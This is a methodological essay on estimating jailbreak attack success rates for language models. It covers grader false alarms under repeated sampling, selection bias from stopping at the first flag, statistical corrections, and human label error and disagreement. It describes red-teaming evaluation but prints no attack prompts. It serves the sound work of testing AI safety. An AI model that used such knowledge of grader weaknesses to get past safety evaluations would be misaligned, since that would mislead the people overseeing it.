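False alarms are unlikely to be independent. If a grader reacts to a prompt's topic, it may flag many harmless responses to that prompt and none to others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models a similar pattern in real attack successes by letting each prompt's success probability follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Applied to false alarms, its formula for the chance of no flag in K attempts is a product of K terms:

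b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1)

The next table compares three graders that all have an average false alarm rate of 1%. The second grader's rate follows the beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9. The third flags 10% of harmless responses on a tenth of the prompts and none on the others.

| Attempts | Independent errors | Beta distribution | A tenth of prompts affected |
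| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 37% | 10% |

Clustering reduces the problem, sometimes by a lot. But labeling one response per prompt can't distinguish these graders, because all three have the same false alarm rate on single responses. The tester needs labels on several responses to the same prompt.

#### One hundred answers to unchanged requests

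Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. Their main experiment had used one response per request, and none of their three graders had flagged any of the model's 50 responses. With 100 responses per request, the prompt-level ASR was 100% with a phrase list, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a prompted grader. One author read the responses and estimated the true figure at about 42%.

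The phrase list's clean result on single responses guarantees little about repeated attempts. Even with no flags in 50 responses, its flag rate could be 5%, which would make at least one flag in 100 attempts almost certain. The prompted grader did far better. If it caught every real success and its errors were independent, the 8 points by which it exceeded the manual estimate would imply a false alarm rate of about 0.15%. The manual estimate was informal, but it suggests that most of the prompted grader's increase from 0% to 50% was real. Limiting every test to one attempt would therefore hide a real risk, since repeated attempts can reveal harmful behaviour that a single response misses.

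### Stopping at the first flag

An attack often stops as soon as the grader flags a response as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the grader then determines which responses exist to be checked. A false alarm can end the attack before the model gives a harmful response.

Suppose each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The results for up to 100 attempts per prompt would be as follows.

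| Outcome | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| At least one harmful response in 100 attempts | 63% |
| At least one flagged response | 85% |
| The first flagged response is harmful | 41% |
| At least one flagged response is harmful | 60% |

Labelling only the first flagged response turns a 22-point overestimate into a 22-point underestimate. If the attack instead makes all 100 attempts and people label every flagged response, the estimate is only about 4 points too low. That takes about 1.9 labels per prompt instead of 0.9.

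A flag that appears only after many failed attempts is more likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows this for automated checks of mathematical answers, and the argument also applies to harm graders. Suppose a grader has a false alarm rate of 1% and never misses a harmful response. If it flags half of the responses to a prompt, about 1% of those flags are false, but if it flags one in 50, about half are false. The grader would flag about one in 100 responses even if the prompt never yielded harmful help.

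The same problem arises when an attack keeps the response with the highest grader score, because this favours responses whose harmfulness the grader overestimates. Some attacks also use a grader's scores to guide the search. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole selection procedure and, where possible, using a separate grader for the final verdict. The two graders may still make some of the same mistakes.

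### Correcting a prompt-level rate

Response-level error rates can't be used directly to correct a prompt-level ASR. In the earlier example, the true prompt-level ASR was 10% and the reported one was 67%. Putting the grader's response-level sensitivity of 90% and false alarm rate of 1% into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 74%, even further from the true rate. The formula requires the chance that the grader flags at least one response to a prompt, which depends on how its false alarms cluster and how many harmful responses each successful prompt produces. A grader with 90% sensitivity misses a single harmful response 10% of the time, but if its errors are independent, it misses all three harmful responses to a prompt only 0.1% of the time.

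#### Labelling the flagged responses

Beyer and colleagues used human labels to check whether false alarms explained the high success rates they got from repeated sampling. Two people labelled 400 responses that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged. Precision was 59% for single responses and 54% where the grader had flagged only one of several responses to a prompt. They used these labels to estimate the chance that each prompt had at least one flagged response that was truly harmful. For one attack on a small Gemma model, this correction lowered the attack success rate over 50 responses only from 73% to 70%, because most of the prompts counted as successes had several flagged responses.

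The corrected single-response rates don't match the stated precision. For the same attack and model, the rate fell from 25% to 20%, but multiplying 25% by a precision of 59% gives 15%. Most of the other single-response rates also fell by about a fifth, which would fit a precision of about 79%.

The small correction over 50 responses also depends on whether the grader's errors are independent. If each of five flags has an independent 54% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 98%. If the five flags are either all correct or all wrong, that chance stays at 54%. The method also doesn't account for successful attacks that the grader fails to flag.

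#### Requiring several flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. An evaluator can then count a prompt as a success only if the grader flags at least two or three responses. With the same grader as before and 100 attempts, this reduces false successes but also misses real ones.

| Flags required | Prompt never yields harmful help | Each response has a 1% chance of being harmful |
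| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 85% |
| 2 | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 8% | 29% |

A higher threshold also changes what the test measures, because it favours prompts that yield harmful help often over those that yield it once, and an attacker may need only one harmful response. The false success rates in the table again assume independent errors. If false alarms cluster, they would pass the higher thresholds more often than the table shows.

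#### Labelling whole prompts

The most reliable method is to draw a random sample of prompts and have people label every response to each one. Each prompt then has one human label (whether any response was harmful) and one grader verdict (whether the grader flagged any). Plain PPI and PPI++ work as before, with prompts in place of responses.

This takes a lot of labelling, since a sample of 100 prompts with 100 attempts per prompt contains 10,000 responses. People can read the flagged responses first and stop at the first harmful one, but they have to read all 100 responses to any prompt that never yields harmful help. Labelling a few random responses per prompt isn't enough, because a prompt-level success may depend on a single response that the sample leaves out. At a true prompt-level ASR of 10%, 100 fully labelled prompts would give an interval of about ±6 percentage points.

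The grader would do little to narrow that interval. In the example with a reported ASR of 67%, the squared correlation between the prompt-level verdicts and the human labels is about 0.04, so PPI++ would reduce the number of prompts that need human labels by about 4%. The number of flags per prompt may predict the human labels better than whether there was any flag.

The tester can save work by making the average response-level ASR the main result, since all the earlier corrections apply to it, and reporting prompt-level rates at several numbers of attempts alongside it. For the prompt-level rates, the tester can label whole prompts at a small K, such as 5 or 10, where false alarms have less chance to accumulate.

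## When human labels disagree or are wrong

Every correction aims at the ASR that human labels would give, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the corrected rate. Suppose people mark 3% of harmful responses as harmless and 3% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true ASR is 10%, the share they mark as harmful is

0.97 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 12.4%

Labelling more responses makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on 12.4%, when the true ASR is 10%. The 95% interval would include the true ASR in about 71% of studies with 400 human labels, but in fewer than 1% with 4,000.

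At a true ASR of 1%, the same error rates give a measured ASR of 3.9%, and three-quarters of the "harmful" labels are wrong. Missed harmful responses and false alarms can also cancel, but at a true ASR of 10%, people would have to miss 27% of harmful responses to offset a 3% false alarm rate.

### Mistakes that look like grader errors

Label errors can make a good grader look bad. A perfect grader would flag exactly the 10% of responses that are harmful, but it would seem to miss 22% of harmful responses when judged against the faulty labels. PPI would change its correct estimate of 10% to 12.4%. The invented grader's sensitivity would appear to be 73% instead of 90%, and the share of labels that PPI++ could save would fall from 39% to 29%.

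These figures assume that people and the grader make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake a confident but useless answer for real help, the grader's verdict matches the human label and its error isn't counted.

Rechecking labels can introduce new bias. A recheck limited to responses marked harmful, like the one for GPT-5.5 in *AI Security Leaderboard*, can remove false alarms but can't find harmful responses that people overlooked, so it can only lower the ASR. Rechecking a random sample of all the labels avoids this.

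### Why people disagree

Some disagreements between human labelers come from careless mistakes. Davis and colleagues describe a model that was asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices and instead explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. A language model graded this as a successful jailbreak, and a person skimming the answer could make the same mistake.

Other disagreements occur because an annotator lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), one of two annotators didn't recognise some obscure abusive terms. Similarly, someone without training in chemistry may be unable to tell a working recipe from a plausible but useless one.

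People can also understand a response and still disagree about whether it is harmful. The same study found responses in which a refusal was followed by harmful content, and remarks whose harmfulness depended on context. Whether partial compliance counts as a successful attack depends on what the tester wants to measure.

Agreement between annotators varies with the material and the scale.

| Source | Annotators | Sample | Scale | Kappa or similar |
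| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 | 100 responses | Yes or no | 0.86 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 18 in total | Part of 3,000 responses, size not given | Four labels | 0.67 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | 2 or more per prompt | 225 borderline prompts | Reduced to safe or harmful | 0.55 |

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people label prompts instead of responses, and chose prompts that a safety classifier had misclassified, so low agreement was likely.

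Agreement also depends on the rating scale. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), two native speakers per language rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. They agreed more closely with the grader once the ratings were reduced to safe or unsafe.

Huang and colleagues' kappa of 0.86 is high, but it is still compatible with the errors in the opening example. If 22% of their 100 responses were successful attacks, as in their full dataset, two annotators disagreed on about 5% of responses. That much disagreement would arise if each annotator independently mislabeled 2.5% of them. Their rule was also unusually clear, because a response counted as a successful attack only if it fully answered the request. Annotators can apply such a rule consistently even if it excludes partial answers that would help an attacker.

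None of these agreement figures shows how expert labels would differ from lay ones. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared labels from two mental-health experts with those from a language model grader, using responses from a simulated counsellor. The grader agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but its kappa with them was only 0.33 to 0.39. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from pathology, where the quality of combined labels from non-pathologists stopped improving after about six people per image. This doesn't show how far their labels remained from those of experts.

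### Majority votes and adjudication

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes tasks that have a correct answer, which a panel of people can only approximate, from tasks where the panel's opinion is the standard. Majority voting makes most sense when there is a correct answer and annotators make mistakes independently. If three annotators each err 3% of the time, their majority errs 0.26% of the time, and the measured ASR falls from 12.4% with one annotator to 10.2% with three.

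A tester can get the same result with an average of 2.06 labels per response instead of 3 by collecting two labels and asking for a third only when they differ. The third person must not see the earlier verdicts, or the labels are no longer independent.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. If most lay readers would mistake the same 3% of harmless responses for working instructions, a majority vote would still add 2.7 points to the ASR. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* warns that larger panels aren't guaranteed to be more reliable, and recommends obtaining true labels for at least a sample when there is a correct answer. For technical instructions, that would usually mean having an expert check them.

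A tester can then treat the lay labels as another grader and correct them with PPI, using a random sample of expert labels. This sample must be large. If lay readers make only those false alarms, about 2.7% of all labels are wrong, and measuring the resulting bias to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,010 expert labels.

Studies that settle disagreements by discussion or review still need a rule for borderline cases, and their rules conflict. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told annotators to err on the side of caution and mark a response unsafe if it felt "60/40 unsafe", although the same guidelines told them to choose "ambiguous" when unsure. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* also called its approach conservative but labeled ambiguous cases non-harmful. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) asked annotators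 to place borderline responses in the middle of a ten-point scale, which could trigger another review. If 5% of responses are borderline, choosing between the first two rules can change the ASR by 5 percentage points.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote treats every annotator as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it, uses repeated labels to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. The usual procedure has three steps:

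1. Start with the majority verdict on each response.
2. Estimate how often each annotator misses harmful responses and raises false alarms, treating those verdicts as true.
3. Recalculate the chance that each response is harmful, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Suppose 10% of responses are harmful. One annotator errs 3% of the time and two others err 20% of the time. If the two less reliable annotators mark a response as harmful and the reliable one doesn't, a majority vote counts it as harmful. The model puts the chance of harm at only

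(0.10 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 5%

Annotators' error rates can be estimated without knowing the true labels because different error rates produce different patterns of agreement. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the ASR and two error rates per annotator. Two annotators give only three numbers for five unknowns, so two labels per response aren't enough without further assumptions.

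The basic model assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If most of them mistake useless instructions for harmful help, the model will label those instructions harmful and rate the one expert who disagrees as unreliable. Adding annotators doesn't solve this. *KαLOS finds Consensus* reports image-labelling experiments in which agreement stayed low when annotators followed two competing conventions, even with more people on each side.

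*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) relaxes the independence assumption for repeated verdicts from a language model. Under some conditions its method needs no human labels, but its results depend more heavily than PPI's on modelling the errors correctly. PPI always needs a labelled sample. Its assumption is easier to defend for a reported ASR, because a tester can usually collect some reliable labels.

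### When there is no single right label

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that some responses have more than one reasonable label, so reducing the labels to one "correct" verdict discards real differences of opinion. Their alternative counts a response as harmful if the share of people who would consider "harmful" a reasonable label exceeds a chosen cut-off.

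The choice of cut-off can change the ASR considerably. Suppose 8% of responses would be marked harmful by everyone, another 10% by 40% of people, and the rest by nobody. The ASR is 8% if at least half of people must mark a response as harmful for it to count, and 18% if a third is enough.

| Definition of the ASR | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Responses that most people would mark as harmful | 8% |
| Average share of people who would mark a response as harmful | 12% |
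| Responses that at least a quarter of people would mark as harmful | 18% |

One label per response, from a randomly chosen person, gives an unbiased estimate of the 12%, so PPI still works if the target is the average share. Guerdan and colleagues object that PPI treats a single rating as the truth, which is a problem if the target is the 8% or the 18%. Small panels don't fully solve this. A majority vote among three random people would give 11.5% on average, not 8%, because two of the three will often call a contested response harmful.

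Guerdan and colleagues also separate real disagreement from the effects of forcing people to choose. An annotator who considers both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable has to pick one in a forced-choice task but can select both in a response-set task. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, choosing a grader by its agreement with forced-choice labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it with response sets.

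An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reports simulations that are more relevant to an attack success rate. On 30% of items, a single rating led to a different decision from the whole population's. That figure is probably too high for most safety tests, because the simulation made every mix of opinions equally likely, while most refusals are uncontroversial. Annotator errors had little effect on which grader came out best but a large effect on the estimated share of positive items. A labelled sample may therefore be good enough to choose a grader but not to correct its count of successful attacks.

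The same version tested five language models on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. The data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose either would also have accepted "toxic". Raising that rate from 0% to 5% doubled the share of comments counted as toxic. At 30%, the grader that agreed best with the forced-choice labels matched people's decisions on 55% of comments, while the best grader matched them on 84%. It's impossible to tell from the data which rate is right, and the language models' own answers implied values from 4% to 44%.

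Letting annotators choose "both are reasonable" would replace this assumption with data. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a grader as three forced-choice ratings.

### A second label or a new response

A tester with a fixed budget has to decide whether to label more responses or label the same ones again. Let s be the share of people who would mark a given response as harmful. With K labels on each of N responses, the variance of the average label is

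[variance of s across responses + average of s(1 − s)/K] / N

A second label on the same response reduces only the disagreement term, s(1 − s)/K, but labeling a new response reduces both terms. For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is therefore lowest with one label per response.

In the opening example, s is 0.97 for harmful responses and 0.03 for harmless ones. The variance of s across responses is 0.0795, and the average of s(1 − s) is 0.0291. Without a grader, 800 labels give the following results.

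| Plan | Responses | Average estimate | 95% interval | Typical distance from the true 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One label each | 800 | 12.4% | ± 2.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Two labels each, averaged | 400 | 12.4% | ± 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | About 389 | 10.2% | ± 3.0 points | 1.6 points |

Averaging two labels is the worst plan because it widens the interval and leaves the bias unchanged. Adjudication also widens the interval but removes most of the bias. In this example, it gives the smaller typical error once the budget exceeds about 140 labels. If people really do disagree and the target is the average share who say "harmful", there is no bias to remove, and one label per response is best.

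In most of the experiments, labelling new items worked better than adding labels to the same items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how a panel will label an item, spreading labels across items did better at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studies explanations of individual neurons' behaviour, found that two raters per item usually worked best, but one was enough when a model's prediction served as a starting estimate. In a safety test, the grader's verdict could serve as a similar starting estimate.

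*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for comparisons between two models, finding that as many as 100 ratings per item could make the results more reproducible for a fixed budget. This doesn't contradict the formula above, which applies to a single average, because some comparisons measure how closely each model matches the human ratings of each item and so need a good estimate for every item.

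#### More labels or more labellers

The formula also assumes that each label comes from a different random person. In practice, a few people often label everything, and some are stricter than others. Suppose the percentage of responses that each annotator labels harmful has a standard deviation of 3 points across annotators. If two people split 800 responses, with one label per response, the interval is about ± 4.7 points. With ten people, it is about ± 2.9. With only two, it would stay above ± 4 points however many responses they labelled.

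*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each annotator's behaviour across items increased the budget needed for significant results. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure. Spreading the work across more annotators leaves each with fewer responses, which makes ordinary agreement tests harder to apply. *AltRA-Test* (2026) can validate graders in that situation, but it needs more items when each item has few labels or the labels are yes-or-no.

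### When a new rubric changes the result

Changing the definition of a successful attack can move the ASR much further than its confidence interval suggests. Huang and colleagues ran several graders' prompts on GPT-4o-mini, using nearly the same 330 responses for each. The precision and recall they report imply the following flagged rates.

| Rubric | What counts as success | Flagged rate | 95% interval |
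| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 8.3% | ± 3.1 points |
| HarmBench | Carrying out the harmful behaviour | 33.9% | ± 5.1 points |
| JailbreakRadar | An answer related to the request | 92.4% | ± 2.9 points |

Human annotators marked 22.1% of the responses as successful under the paper's own rule. Some of the spread comes from the grader misapplying the rubrics, and measuring how much would require human labels made under each rubric. But a better grader wouldn't necessarily remove the spread. When Huang and colleagues used the stronger GPT-5.1 with the StrongREJECT rubric, precision and recall fell to zero, which they attribute to the rubric's strictness. Their own grader reached 97% accuracy partly because its instructions closely follow the rule the human annotators used.

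A rubric can also change which model looks safer. In *IndicSafe*, the grader marked 20.7% of GPT-4o Mini's responses as unsafe and 12.9% of Cohere Command A's. It marked a further 4.7% and 19.1% as ambiguous. Counting ambiguous responses as failures raises the rates to 25.4% and 32.0%, which reverses the order. These aren't strictly ASRs, because a quarter of the prompts were harmless. With 6,000 responses per model, the textbook intervals extend only about 1 point either way, but the change in rubric moves Command A's rate by 19 points. Some of the ambiguous responses may be unfinished, because the test capped every response at 200 tokens.
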